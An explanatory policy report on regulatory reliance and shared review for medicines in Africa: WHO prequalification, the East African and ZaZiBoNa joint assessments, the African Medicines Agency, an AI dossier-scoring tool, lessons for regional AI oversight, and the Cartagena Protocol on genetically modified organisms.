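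South Africa handled lenacapavir under its national procedure. It received the application in March 2025 and approved the drug at the end of October, only days before Zambia did. Reliance allowed Zambia's smaller agency to reach a decision at about the same time with 12 working days of review.

In 2025, national agencies met the 90-day target for 53 percent of prequalified products, down from 69 percent in 2024. For products that foreign regulators had approved, the share rose from 46 to 67 percent. Roldão Santos puts the median time for these products in 2025 at 111 working days, or about five months, including the time companies spent answering questions.

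Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* estimates that ordinary national registration takes at least two years, compared with a median of 90 days under the collaborative procedure. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* gives a much longer figure of four to seven years, measured from a company's first application anywhere to registration in the last of 20 African countries. That period includes the original assessment and any time the company waited before applying in Africa, so it isn't comparable with the 90 days, which start only after the WHO has finished its work and the company has applied.

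The comparison of West African agencies gives the average number of calendar days that generic medicines took in 2023 by different routes within the same agency.

| Route | Ghana | Nigeria | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 56 | 247 | 150 |
| Verification of a WHO-prequalified generic | 118 | 60 | 30 |

Verification was four or five times as fast as full review in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, but took twice as long as full review in Ghana. A few slow applications or companies' delays in answering questions may have raised the Ghanaian average, so it doesn't prove that reliance creates work. It does show that a foreign report doesn't guarantee a quick decision. A three-month wait before an official opens the application would cancel out the time saved on the assessment.

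Agencies also use the procedure unevenly. They had made 1,712 registrations through it by the end of 2025, including 198 that year. Only one of the 198 was for a prequalified vaccine, although the WHO had aimed for 35.

### How the WHO decides which regulators others can trust

For years, the WHO called the most trusted agencies "stringent regulatory authorities". An agency qualified mainly because its country belonged to, or had ties to, a body founded by the United States, the EU and Japan to harmonise technical rules for medicines. Membership was easy to check but didn't measure how well an agency worked, and an agency outside the group couldn't qualify by improving.

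The WHO is replacing this category with WHO-Listed Authorities. An agency must first have a regulatory system at maturity level 3, according to Devex's *WHO's new listed authority scheme and its benefits*, and then pass a performance evaluation. The 56 countries on a transitional list from 2022 have until 31 March 2027 to complete the process. Even agencies with strong reputations have had to go through it, and the WHO listed those of Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom only in August 2025 (WHO, 2025).

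By December 2025, the list contained 41 authorities in 38 countries. Indonesia joined that year, which shows that a middle-income country can qualify. The WHO (2025) lists each authority for a specified scope, so an agency listed for vaccines may not be listed for other medicines. An agency that relies on a listed authority has to check that the scope covers the product and the kind of work it wants to use.

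A listing indicates that an authority is competent, but doesn't require it to share its reports or assess drugs that its own population doesn't need. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo found that only the European, American and Swiss regulators have specific routes for products intended mainly for low- and middle-income countries.

### What stays with the relying agency

The WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) sets out six principles:

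- **Universality:** any agency may rely on others, including large and well-funded ones.
- **Sovereignty:** each country decides whether, when and on whom to rely.
- **Transparency:** an agency should publish how it uses other regulators' work and why it chose them.
- **Legal basis:** reliance must fit national and regional law.
- **Consistency:** an agency should treat similar products in the same way.
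- **Competency:** an agency needs enough expertise to judge the assessments it uses.

Under the WHO's definition of reliance, the relying agency remains responsible and accountable for its decision. If lenacapavir turned out to harm patients in Zambia, the Zambian regulator would have to restrict or withdraw it there, and couldn't use the European assessment as an excuse. The WHO (2026) likewise states in its July 2026 list of trusted regulators for medical devices that responsibility for using the list lies with the users.

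According to the WHO, a country's own regulator still has to monitor side effects, carry out market surveillance, and oversee local manufacturing and distribution. A European assessor can't tell whether a wholesaler in Lusaka left a shipment in the sun or whether a shop there sells counterfeits.

Uganda relies on foreign regulators so that its own inspectors can focus on other factories. *Registration and local production of essential medicines in Uganda* explains that the country's medicines regulator used to inspect every manufacturer, at home and abroad. Under guidelines from 2016, it reviews documents instead if a well-established authority oversees the factory. In 2012, about 20 percent of Uganda's registered products came from countries that had such an authority or belonged to an international inspection scheme, while 60 percent came from India, which met neither condition. Reviewing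 documents for the first group leaves inspectors more time for the Indian factories, which they still have to visit.

### Delay at the reference authority

An agency that relies on one organisation also inherits its delays. The WHO prequalified the first mpox vaccine in September 2024, after outbreaks had begun in Africa and nearly two years after European and North American countries had started using it. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo attribute such delays partly to the small permanent staff of the prequalification programme, which depends heavily on outside consultants. The programme's capacity has probably fallen since then, because 35 experienced people left the WHO's regulation and prequalification department in 2025.

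A national agency could have asked to use a European or American assessment of the vaccine instead. But approval alone might not have brought any doses, because international buyers often require prequalification. In March 2025, the WHO proposed a shorter review for products that a listed authority has already approved. That should reduce duplicated work. The WHO would still wait for manufacturers to apply under the draft, and Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo argue that it should also look for suitable products itself.

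WHO prequalification also covers only some of the products an agency must regulate. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo cite an estimate that prequalified products account for about 10 percent of the WHO's list of essential medicines. The programme concentrates on vaccines, HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and a few other areas, but a national agency must also regulate the antibiotics, cough syrup and blood pressure drugs that a pharmacist in Lilongwe sells.

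### Products made only for export

A regulator may have less reason to examine a drug closely if nobody in its own country will take it. Local doctors will have no side effects to report, and local newspapers are less likely to notice a bad batch. An importing agency relying on a foreign approval should therefore check whether it allows the drug to be sold in the exporting country. Since 1969, a WHO certification scheme has helped agencies do this by having the exporting country's regulator issue a certificate stating whether the product is authorised for its own market.

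Export-only approval can leave importing agencies without the documents they need, though it doesn't always mean the assessment was weak, as lenacapavir's European review for use abroad shows. The WHO has added some export-only products to its prequalified list because a stringent regulator had approved them. It hadn't written full assessment and inspection reports of its own on these products, so it had none to share, and companies couldn't use collaborative registration for them. The WHO's *Expanded abridged prequalification pathways* identifies this gap. A buyer in Malawi could find such a drug on a WHO list even though the national agency had no WHO report on it.

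### The syrups in The Gambia

In 2022, at least 70 children in The Gambia died of acute kidney injury. A National Assembly committee investigated the deaths and linked them to syrups from Maiden Pharmaceuticals, an Indian company. Manneh's *Parliament releases report on AKI that killed 70 children* names Atlantic Pharmaceuticals as the importer. A promethazine solution and three cough and cold syrups contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, industrial chemicals that can be fatal if swallowed.

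Njie (2022) reported in *Parliamentary investigation finds no cause of AKI deaths* that the committee held Maiden culpable but said the exact scientific cause of the deaths was still under investigation. Maiden denied the allegations. India's drug regulator also disputed the finding in a letter to the WHO that December, according to Fortune India.

The committee said that a drug manufacturer should hold raw materials in quarantine until its quality-control staff have tested them, take samples at each stage of production, and certify the final product. "It is obvious this was not done for the contaminated products," the committee wrote. Importers, pharmacists and parents normally assume that the manufacturer has made these checks.

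The committee's recommendations point to gaps in The Gambia as well. In *Gambia panel recommends Maiden Pharmaceuticals be held culpable for cough syrup deaths*, Spargo reports that the committee wanted the Medicines Control Agency to ensure that all imported medicines are properly registered and to check manufacturers' backgrounds, including by visiting their factories. This suggests that the agency had not been doing both reliably.

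Testing on arrival might have caught the problem, but The Gambia had no laboratory that could do it and depended on tests in India. India's health ministry said in October 2022 that importing countries usually test such products before releasing them, so Indian officials could point to a test in The Gambia.

The deaths show the danger of an importing country assuming that a regulator checks a licensed factory abroad. This trust is looser than reliance in the WHO's sense, which requires an assessment to rely on. The WHO hadn't prequalified the syrups.

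Even if collaborative registration had covered the syrups, it wouldn't have removed all the danger. The confidential reports describe a product and its factory at the time the assessors examined them, but a factory can pass an inspection and later buy contaminated solvent, so someone still has to test samples from the market. Since 2025, the WHO's training for regulators has included how to detect these two chemicals in high-risk ingredients.

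### Whether reliance keeps agencies weak

One could object that an agency that always uses others' assessments never learns to make its own. A government may also see little reason to pay for assessors when the World Health Organization provides reports for free.

The record in Africa doesn't support the strong version of this objection. The number of agencies at level 3 in the WHO's African Region rose from two in 2018 to seven in 2025, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Progress Report Regional Strategy of Medical Products* (2025). Ethiopia reached the level later that year and Mozambique in 2026. Counting Egypt, which belongs to another WHO region, ten African countries have now reached it, and all but Egypt take part in collaborative registration.

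That is weaker evidence for reliance than it looks, because 42 of Africa's 54 countries take part, so chance alone would put about eight of any ten in the scheme. Most participants remain below level 3. Part of the rise since 2018 may also reflect measurement, since the WHO launched the benchmarking tool that year and an agency can't have a confirmed level until the WHO has assessed it. The figures show that agencies can rely on others and still become stronger, but not that reliance made them stronger.

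Relying on the WHO could plausibly help an agency build its own capacity to assess medicines. Officials in the procedure read complete assessments by experienced colleagues, including the questions those colleagues asked the company. Some then work as WHO assessors. In 2025, ten people from an African pool of assessors worked on prequalification. Ghana's 56-day full reviews also show that an agency can rely on the WHO for some products and still assess others itself.

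Governments and donors were also responsible for much of the progress. The WHO attributes Ethiopia's promotion to sustained investment, and in 2025 it helped 19 countries carry out plans to improve their agencies. A government that joined the procedure but spent nothing on its own staff would probably make much less progress.

The objection is stronger against purchasing rules. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo point out that a manufacturer approved by a mature national agency can't sell to the main international buyers without prequalification. A finance minister who funds a better agency may therefore gain little for local industry. The rules can also disadvantage countries whose agencies are still developing. The Bangladeshi company Incepta obtained a national licence for an oral cholera vaccine in 2020, but it can't apply for prequalification because the WHO doesn't yet consider the country's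 regulator functional for vaccines.

Regional agencies offer another way to build skills, by having assessors from several countries review a dossier together.

### Conditions for reliance

Reliance worked for medicines when most of the following conditions held. Nearly all of them held for lenacapavir in Zambia, but very few did for the Gambian syrups.

1. **A company can't legally sell the product without the national agency's approval.** This gives it a reason to file a dossier and consent to sharing. The agency also has to stop unregistered imports, or companies can skip the procedure.
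2. **A competent authority has assessed this particular product.** A factory licence or an approval of a similar drug is not enough.
3. **Someone independent has measured that authority's competence.** The measurement should cover the relevant type of product and work.
4. **The relying agency can read the full reports.** This usually requires the company's consent, a confidentiality agreement and a secure way to share documents.
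5. **The agency can confirm that the local product is the same.** It needs the composition, the factory and the specifications, as well as the brand name.
6. **Its own staff can judge local conditions.** They don't need to repeat the trials, but they must understand the reports well enough to notice when an assumption doesn't hold in their country.
7. **The reference authority works quickly enough, or there is another one to use.** The relying agency also needs a deadline of its own.
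8. **News of changes and defects reaches the agency after approval.** It must also collect reports of side effects and test samples from the market itself.
9. **The agency can refuse, suspend or withdraw the product.** Otherwise it is responsible for a decision that it has no power to change.

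## Shared medicines review in East and Southern Africa and the African Medicines Agency

A company that wants to sell a generic drug across Africa has to apply to each national agency separately. *The African Medicines Agency* (Ismail, Darko and colleagues, 2026) notes that neighbouring countries have sometimes approved the same generic several years apart. A manufacturer may well decide that a country of two million people isn't worth another set of forms and fees. Delese Mimi Darko, who heads the new African Medicines Agency, writes in *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (The New Times, 2026) that companies lose time and money this way, but that patients suffer more because good products reach them late.

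The agencies also repeat work that few of them have the staff to do. Burundi's agency had three reviewers for the 68 applications it received in 2021, and Rwanda's had 15 for 615, according to *Regulatory performance of the East African Community joint assessment procedure* (Mashingia, Ngum and colleagues, 2023). If both receive the same dossier, both have to check the same shelf-life data. East and Southern Africa each have a joint review scheme, in which regulators from several countries assess one application together but each country still makes its own final decision.

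### Joint review in the East African Community

The East African Community, a regional bloc, began harmonising its medicines rules in 2012 and started joint reviews in July 2015. Seven agencies take part: Burundi's, Kenya's, Rwanda's, South Sudan's, Tanzania's, Uganda's and Zanzibar's. Zanzibar is part of Tanzania but has its own regulator. Mashingia and colleagues set out the official schedule.

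1. The company sends its dossier to Tanzania's agency, which checks by day 10 that it is complete.
2. Tanzania's agency schedules the review by day 45, and Uganda's leads any factory inspection, which can add 180 days.
3. Assessors from two agencies complete a first review by day 65.
4. All seven agencies discuss the dossier at a joint session by day 90 and send the company their questions. There can be up to three rounds.
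5. The Community's secretariat receives the joint recommendation by day 270 and sends the company a letter by day 300.
6. The company applies to each country where it wants to sell the drug, by day 360, and pays the national fees. Each agency then has 90 working days to decide.

If the WHO or one of its listed authorities has already approved the drug, the assessors do an abridged review of its benefits and risks.

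Small agencies gain most from the joint inspections. Burundi has two factory inspectors and South Sudan three, while Uganda has 37 and Tanzania 92, according to *Performance analysis of EAC joint GMP inspections (2016–2022)*. Each joint team has two inspectors from experienced agencies and one from a weaker agency, who learns on the job. Of the 37 factories inspected jointly, 24 earned a three-year certificate.

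### Where East Africa lost time

Mashingia and colleagues studied the 69 products that the scheme recommended between 2018 and 2021. Mashingia works at the secretariat that coordinates the scheme, but the paper reports the delays openly. The median time to a recommendation was over 900 days in 2018, 311 in 2019, 274 in 2020 and 606 in 2021, against a target of 465. The scheme has since become faster. In *Pharmaceutical regulatory harmonization in Africa*, Niyibizi, Mugisha and colleagues (2026) cite a median of 259 days for 2023, compared with 553 in 2015, even though yearly applications rose from nine to 44.

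For the 13 products recommended in 2018, regulators spent a median of 327 days on their part of the assessment and companies spent 176. For the nine recommended in 2021, the medians were 316 and 90 days. The samples are small, but they suggest that more of the delay was inside the agencies, so they only partly support Mashingia and colleagues, who mostly blame companies for answering questions slowly. Some assessors finished their reports late, and the agencies had no common computer system for exchanging dossiers. In 2020, companies waited a median of 140 days for the letter announcing the result, against a target of 30, because the secretariat was slow to approve official letters.

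National approval after the joint recommendation often took longer than the joint review. The target for national approval is 116 calendar days, and all five agencies with usable data missed it by a wide margin.

| Agency | Reviewers | Applications in 2021 | Median days from joint recommendation to national approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burundi | 3 | 68 | 965 |
| Kenya | 28 | 909 | 683 |
| Rwanda | 15 | 615 | 649 |
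| Uganda | 30 | 849 | 582 |
| Tanzania | 55 | 858 (2019) | 515 |

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agencies. The 116 days start when a company applies for national approval, whereas Mashingia and colleagues counted from the day the secretariat notified the agency. Companies have two years to apply, so the medians may include months before an agency had an application to decide. Some companies also paid their fees late after applying.

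The agencies also caused some of the delay. National rules required a scientific committee to consider the product before an agency could issue a certificate, even though the agency had already taken part in the joint review. Niyibizi and colleagues cite a more recent median of seven months for national registration, which is shorter but still more than twice the three-month target they give.

Mashingia and colleagues also found that companies don't apply to all seven agencies. Tanzania authorised 68 products over the four years, more than any other member. These figures count authorisations, not sales, so a drug could be authorised in Kenya and never reach a pharmacy there. Faster reviews also don't help with drugs that no company submits. A study that Niyibizi and colleagues cite found that 28 percent of essential medicines in Kenya, 40 percent in Uganda and 50 percent in Tanzania were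 not registered.

The delays have made the scheme less attractive to companies. *What makes joint assessment procedures attractive to the innovative industry* reports a survey in which many companies concluded that the ordinary national route was faster and preferred it. The scheme has also stayed small. In about ten years, it reviewed some 202 products and recommended 107, according to *Evaluation of good review practices in member authorities*. Kenya alone received more than four times as many applications in 2021.

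### ZaZiBoNa

The Southern African scheme, ZaZiBoNa, takes its name from Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia, whose agencies founded it without a treaty in 2013. The agencies held their first joint session that October, and the region's health ministers endorsed the scheme a year later. All 16 countries of the Southern African Development Community now take part, nine of them as active members, according to *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa Collaborative*. Active members must have enough staff to assess dossiers or inspect factories, and a law requiring medicines to be registered.

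*Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu et al., 2020) describes how the scheme works. A company files the same dossier with at least two active members and pays each one's fee. A coordinator asks one country to write the assessment and another to check it, and the WHO then reviews the quality of both reports. Assessors from all the participating countries meet every three months to agree on a recommendation. The countries take turns hosting and paying for these meetings. Each country then decides for itself whether to register the drug, since the recommendation is not binding.

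Zimbabwe's agency organises the factory inspections. Each team has a lead inspector, a second inspector and an observer, all from different countries. The teams make four trips a year and visit two factories on each. If the WHO or a stringent regulator has already inspected a factory, the team can review documents instead of visiting.

By October 2019, the assessors had finished with 203 products. They recommended 56 percent and rejected 20 percent, and companies withdrew the rest. The rejections are a good sign that the assessors read the dossiers critically. In most years the median time to a recommendation was nine months, the target, but in 2018 it was 18 months. By the end of 2021, the scheme had assessed 333 dossiers, with a median time of 12 months.

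Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo compare those 12 months favourably with the 650 days that some national procedures take. According to *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa*, ZaZiBoNa's target period starts when assessors first discuss an application at a session and ends with the joint recommendation. The comparison therefore makes the scheme look faster than it is, because the target period leaves out the earlier work within each country and the national decision afterwards.

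A later evaluation, cited by Niyibizi and colleagues, found that each recommendation cost $2,768, not much more than the $2,000 that Tanzania or Uganda charges to register one generic. Countries later registered 152 of 235 products, or 65 percent.

Because each country already has the dossier, ZaZiBoNa avoids the second round of applications that slows the process in East Africa. But Sithole and colleagues, two of whom work at Zimbabwe's agency, found other delays. Some countries sent the assessors' questions to the company late or not at all, so a company could hear about the same drug from different countries at different times. Some companies also gave different dossiers to different countries, which makes a joint assessment much harder to use.

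ZaZiBoNa handles only a small part of its members' work. It accounted for 11 percent of Zimbabwe's registrations in 2017 and 2019 and 4 percent in 2018, according to *Evaluation of the Regulatory Review Process in Zimbabwe*. Sharing reviews also takes staff and money. A version of the scheme for animal medicines stalled because the agencies had no assessors to spare and no funds for meetings, according to *Veterinary medicinal product regulation in sub-Saharan Africa*. That version has since resumed.

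### The African Medicines Agency

The African Union endorsed the idea of a continental medicines agency in 2015 and adopted a treaty in February 2019. The treaty came into force in November 2021, after 15 countries had ratified it. The African Medicines Agency, based in Kigali, Rwanda, began full operations in October 2025. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo attribute the slow start to political disagreements, shortages of money and differing views among regulators. In October 2026, Nigeria became the 34th of the African Union's 55 member states to ratify the treaty (Obinna, 2026, *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state*).

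Under the treaty, the agency can assess selected priority medicines, coordinate factory inspections and joint reviews of clinical trials, and test samples from the market. It can also help countries without a laboratory get their drugs tested. It can't authorise medicines. Ismail and colleagues, who include the agency's director-general, explain that it gives scientific opinions, which national regulators can use as far as their own laws allow.

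The European Medicines Agency also gives scientific opinions, but the European Commission bases binding decisions on them. When the Commission authorises a drug, the company can sell it in all 27 EU countries without applying to each national regulator. After a favourable opinion from the African agency, a company could still need 34 national decisions. The EU can work this way because its members share medicines law and have agreed to be bound by it. African countries' laws differ much more, and sovereignty was a prominent concern in the treaty debates. The advisory design probably made it easier for governments to join, but it keeps the national step that took so long in East Africa.

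Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo cite an estimate that the agency needs $100 million for its first five years. Split equally among 34 countries, that would be nearly $600,000 each per year. A conference of the member states sets the contributions, and the agency can also raise money from other sources. In April 2026, Niyibizi and colleagues wrote that the agency was still recruiting staff.

The agency spent most of its first year building its organisation. On 26 October 2026, it set up seven technical committees, according to allAfrica's *L'AMA ouvre deux pôles pour «renforcer les capacités de production locales»* (2026). Under the treaty, such committees do the scientific work, including reviewing dossiers. The next day, the agency opened two centres in Kigali. allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Opens Key Regulatory Hubs in Kigali* (2026) reports that one will coordinate training for regulators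 and the other is meant to help local manufacturers bring products to market. *Substandard and Falsified Medicines, Regulatory Capacity and Public Health* describes the agency's joint reviews and inspections in 2026 as early or pilot work. It is therefore too soon to tell whether a continental opinion will speed up national approvals.

### An AI tool for sorting dossiers

Regulators can also save time by reading less of each dossier. South Africa's medicines regulator inherited about 16,000 unfinished applications in 2018. In a pilot to clear them, assessors scored the risks of each generic from 1 to 5 on features such as how complicated it is to make, then concentrated on the riskiest parts of its dossier. Assessing quality this way took 68 days, compared with a median of 272 days for a full review. But scoring a dossier by hand took about two working days.

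*Development and validation of an artificial intelligence proof-of-concept tool* (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, a program that does the scoring. LEXI uses a small open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. It finds the relevant passages in a dossier, scores each feature and shows the assessor which passages it used. It runs on the regulator's own computers, so the companies' confidential data stay there.

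The team tested LEXI on 60 dossiers, 30 from South Africa's regulator and 30 from Botswana's. Its classification of products as high-risk or low-risk matched the human assessors' in 55 cases, or 91.7 percent. It took about an hour and a half per dossier instead of 16 hours. Four of the five errors were false alarms, which only meant some extra reading. In the fifth, LEXI classed a high-risk product as low-risk, so an assessor relying on it might have read too little.

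LEXI caught 31 of the 32 high-risk products, but with so few cases the true rate could be as low as 84 percent. At that rate, it would miss nearly 50 of 300 high-risk dossiers instead of about nine. The result from Botswana may also be too favourable, because the developer adjusted the program during the test to cope with applicants' inconsistent file names. One standard file name appeared in 11 versions. Three of the paper's authors were affiliated with the developer and a fourth with its sister company, although Danks and colleagues state that the developer had no part in setting the correct answers or the pass mark.

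The time saving applies only to an agency that already scores risks by hand. For any other agency, LEXI adds a step, which is worthwhile if assessors then skip the low-risk parts. An AI regulator could use a similar program to sort register entries or developers' safety reports, but it would first need examples scored by experts. The South African regulator had 210 such examples. A new AI office would have to build its collection from nothing, which it could do faster with its neighbours.

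### What a regional AI body could share

The African Medicines Agency covers medical products, so countries would need a separate body or a new agreement to share oversight of general-purpose AI. Assessments would in one way be easier to share for AI models than for drugs, because a given version of a model has the same parameters in Kigali and Kampala, while the same drug may come from different factories. One team could test the model for the whole region, as long as it checked whether the developer used different safeguards or settings in different countries.

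Staff are the most obvious thing to share. If each of the seven East African governments could spare one AI specialist, that person would have to cover model testing, cybersecurity and law alone, whereas a shared team of seven could specialise. ZaZiBoNa's way of dividing the work would suit developers' safety reports well. One country would review the report on a new model, a second would check the review, and all the others would receive the result. A shared set of tests could also cover more languages than any one country's staff speak.

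A regional body could also negotiate with developers. The seven East African agencies serve nearly 200 million people, and a company that ignores a request from Burundi alone might answer one from all seven. The body could ask for test results, early notice of serious defects and permission to run its own tests. The region would have much less leverage than the EU, though, because it would bring developers less revenue than its population suggests. It would have more leverage if its governments agreed not to buy models from developers that refused these requests.

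The comparison with medicines is weakest on companies' incentive to cooperate. A drug company needs national approval to sell a medicine, but an AI developer can generally release a model in East Africa without any. A regional AI body would therefore receive no dossiers and have no approval to withhold. It would have to work mainly from public reports and its own tests until its member states passed laws that gave developers a reason to cooperate.

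Speed would be another problem, because East Africa's joint review and national registration together still take roughly 16 months, even after recent improvements, and a frontier model may be out of date by then. A regional AI body should therefore publish findings about particular model versions within weeks instead of trying to approve models. Its members could agree in advance that within, say, 14 days of a serious finding, each national regulator will either act on it or publish its reasons for not doing so. This would prevent findings from going unread for two years while preserving each country's right to decide.

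A regional body could also weaken the national offices it is meant to help. A country with two AI specialists that sends one to the regional team halves its own capacity. Short, rotating secondments would reduce the loss, and the specialists would bring their experience home. Shared testing also spreads mistakes. If the regional team missed a model's dangerous answers in Luganda, every member would be falsely reassured, so countries should still run a few tests of their own.

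The African Medicines Agency took ten years to go from endorsement to full operations, which would be far too slow for AI. A few willing agencies could instead start without a treaty, as ZaZiBoNa's founders did in 2013. But ZaZiBoNa has no legal standing of its own, and companies can't file with it or pay it directly. A similar AI group would need one member to sign contracts with developers on behalf of the others. If the work proved useful, a treaty could later provide a permanent budget and staff.

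Enforcement would have to remain national. In Uganda, for example, only national authorities can inspect a hospital, order a bank to stop using a model or hear a customer's complaint under Ugandan law. They also have to decide which risks the country will accept. A regional team might discover that a model readily helps with mobile-money fraud, but Ugandans would be no safer unless a Ugandan official read the finding and alerted the banks.

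## Genetically modified organisms under the Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty that governments adopted in January 2000, lets an importing country approve or refuse a genetically modified seed before the first shipment, even if the country's regulator is very small. More than 170 countries have joined. Many have few geneticists or ecologists, and most companies that develop modified crops are based elsewhere, so these countries are in much the same position as countries that import frontier models.

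The Protocol applies to living modified organisms, meaning living things with a new combination of genetic material produced by modern biotechnology. A kernel of modified maize counts because it can grow, but flour ground from it doesn't.

### Advance informed agreement

The main procedure, advance informed agreement, covers organisms intended for release into the environment, such as seed for planting. Suppose a Brazilian company wants to sell insect-resistant maize seed in Mozambique. Both countries are parties to the treaty. The treaty text, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000), sets out the following steps.

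1. Before the first shipment, Brazil notifies Mozambique's biosafety authority in writing, or makes the company do so. The notification describes the seed and its modification, and includes any existing risk assessment.
2. Within 90 days, the authority acknowledges the notification. It states whether the notification looks complete and whether it will follow Mozambique's own rules or the Protocol's.
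3. The authority ensures that somebody assesses the risks to plants, animals and human health. It can require the company to carry out the assessment, and to pay for it.
4. Within 270 days of receiving the notification, the authority approves the import, prohibits it, asks for more information or extends the deadline. It must give reasons unless it approves without conditions.
5. If new scientific information appears later, the authority can change its decision. It then has 30 days to inform the company and the other parties, with reasons.

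The authority can take longer than the 270-day limit to decide on an application. Days spent waiting for information do not count toward the limit, and the treaty sets no maximum for an extension. An office with two scientists could therefore keep an application open for years without breaking the rules.

If the authority misses a deadline, the company still has no permission to ship. The importing country can waive this default by telling the company at the start that it may ship after at least 90 days without waiting for written consent. The default matters a great deal for weak regulators, because an understaffed office would otherwise approve seeds it had not reviewed. It protects the country from unexamined products but also keeps useful seeds from farmers.

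Making the exporter pay for the risk assessment removes the obstacle of cost. If an assessment takes two ecologists 40 days each at $500 a day (invented figures), it costs $40,000, which could be a large part of a small authority's budget but is a minor expense for a seed company. The treaty allows the authority either to have the company do the assessment or to choose its own assessor and bill the company. The second option is better, because a company that does its own assessment also picks the field sites. It could truthfully report no harm to insects near São Paulo, although the insects and wild plants around Maputo are different. Under either option, an official in Maputo must know enough to notice when an assessment doesn't apply to local species.

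The exporting country must also legally require the exporter's information to be accurate, a less conspicuous rule that may be just as valuable. If the company misleads Mozambique, it therefore breaks the law in Brazil, where it has its offices and money.

That rule binds only parties, however, and the United States, which grows more modified crops than any other country, has never joined. Mozambique can apply its own import law to American seed, but the treaty does not oblige the American government to notify Mozambique or to require accurate information from the company.

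### Grain and the Biosafety Clearing-House

Most of the trade in modified crops is in grain for food, animal feed or processing, for which the Protocol has a lighter procedure. A government that approves a crop for its own market must publish the decision within 15 days if the crop might be exported, but the exporter doesn't have to notify each importing country. Officials elsewhere have to notice the announcement and decide, under their own law, whether to let the grain in. A developing country without such a law can declare that it will decide on first imports within 270 days, after a risk assessment. If it misses that deadline, this counts as neither consent nor refusal, so customs officers may have no decision to apply when a shipment arrives.

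The shipping documents must state that the cargo "may contain" living modified organisms and isn't meant for release into the environment. But maize sold as food can also be planted, and in a bad year a farmer may eat most of a sack and plant the rest.

Each party must post its biosafety laws, its final decisions on imports and releases, and summaries of its risk assessments in the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online database that the treaty created. A company can keep some commercial information secret, but not the summary of the risk assessment. An official in Maputo who is reviewing a genetically modified maize can therefore look up how South Africa assessed it and ask a named contact about it. The summaries are much less detailed than the confidential reports that medicines agencies share with each other, and the database contains only what governments submit.

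The parties also negotiate common guidance. At their October 2026 meetings in Yerevan, they made decisions on the risk assessment of modified organisms and other subjects, according to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). A small authority can compare a company's assessment with such guidance.

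### Biosafety frameworks paid for by donors

To use these rights, a country needs a law, an authority to receive notifications, and people who can assess them. The Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects in developing countries, became the main source of money for putting these in place. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) handled much of the work, helping governments draft "national biosafety frameworks" that covered law, procedures and monitoring.

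The drafting of frameworks spread quickly. The GEF Evaluation Office (2006) examined projects to develop frameworks in 100 countries and then in 20 more, but counted only 12 countries with projects to put one into practice. Support of some kind had reached 142 countries, and the office credited it with helping them ratify the treaty early. But the fund's own evaluators also found that the projects had underestimated how much time and money the work would take.

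Turning drafts into functioning systems was slower. The UN Environment Evaluation Office's *Terminal evaluation of selected UNEP GEF biosafety implementation projects* covers fifteen countries, where the projects took about four or five years each. The GEF later approved another 37 projects for implementation and related work, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Financial Mechanism and Resource Mobilization*. All these figures are for projects, which are much easier to count than working laws. A government can finish a project with a good draft law that its parliament never passes, or pass the law and then lose the few people who understood it.

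Countries must also report on how they carry out the treaty, and many have done so with donors' help. The Convention on Biological Diversity lists about $970,000 for second national reports from 41 countries and $924,000 for reports from another 39, or roughly $24,000 per country. Some governments may have accepted money they didn't need, but one that couldn't find $24,000 for a report would struggle to maintain a laboratory that detects modified genes. Even if a donor buys the equipment, the laboratory needs money every year for reagents, repairs and technicians' salaries.

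An AI office set up with donor money would face the same problem, probably sooner, because its specialists could earn far more in industry. A project that pays five salaries for three years should at least have the finance ministry's written commitment to pay them in the fourth year.

### Zambia's refusal of food aid

In 2002, drought caused severe food shortages across southern Africa. The United States offered maize, some of it genetically modified, through the UN's World Food Programme. Zambia's president, Levy Mwanawasa, refused it, although more than two million Zambians needed food. The government sent a team of scientists abroad to study genetically modified food, and confirmed the refusal after they returned.

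Zambian officials worried that modified maize might harm people's health. Americans eat it mostly in processed foods, while many Zambians eat maize at almost every meal, so American experience was imperfect evidence that it was safe for Zambians. Officials also feared that farmers might plant the kernels, which could spread modified genes to local varieties and put exports to Europe at risk.

Zambia could not have used the Protocol's advance informed agreement procedure. The Protocol came into force only in September 2003, and food aid would have come under the lighter procedure for grain anyway. Zambia also had no biosafety law. It had to decide whether to accept the maize during a food crisis, with little ability to test the maize or the claims about it.

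Zimbabwe and Mozambique accepted genetically modified maize on the condition that it was milled first. This condition suits a country with few scientists, because flour can't grow and any official can check that a sack contains flour. Milling removed the risk to local crops without anyone having to assess it. It didn't address concerns about health, which is why it didn't resolve Zambia's objections.

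### Kenya's ban, and thirteen years of argument

Kenya already had a regulatory system for genetically modified organisms when it banned genetically modified food. It had passed a Biosafety Act in 2009, set up a National Biosafety Authority and issued four sets of regulations. According to Kenya's Court of Appeal in *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025), the Cabinet directed the health minister on 8 November 2012 to use public health law to prohibit the open cultivation of modified crops and the import of modified food and feed.

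Two months earlier, a French team had reported tumours in rats that ate modified maize, and the study is widely seen as the trigger for the ban. The journal retracted the study in 2013 because the groups of rats were too small for firm conclusions. Kenya kept the ban, which was supposed to last until a review of the health evidence. A task force under Professor Kihumbu Thairu finished that review in 2014, but the government never released the task force's report.

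On 3 October 2022, during another drought, the Cabinet lifted the ban, citing the task force's recommendation. Kenyans couldn't read the document that was meant to explain why modified food was now acceptable. Nine days later, the Biosafety Authority approved the release of MON 810, an insect-resistant maize. Kenya's agricultural research organisation and the African Agricultural Technology Foundation, a non-profit group, had applied for approval in June 2015.

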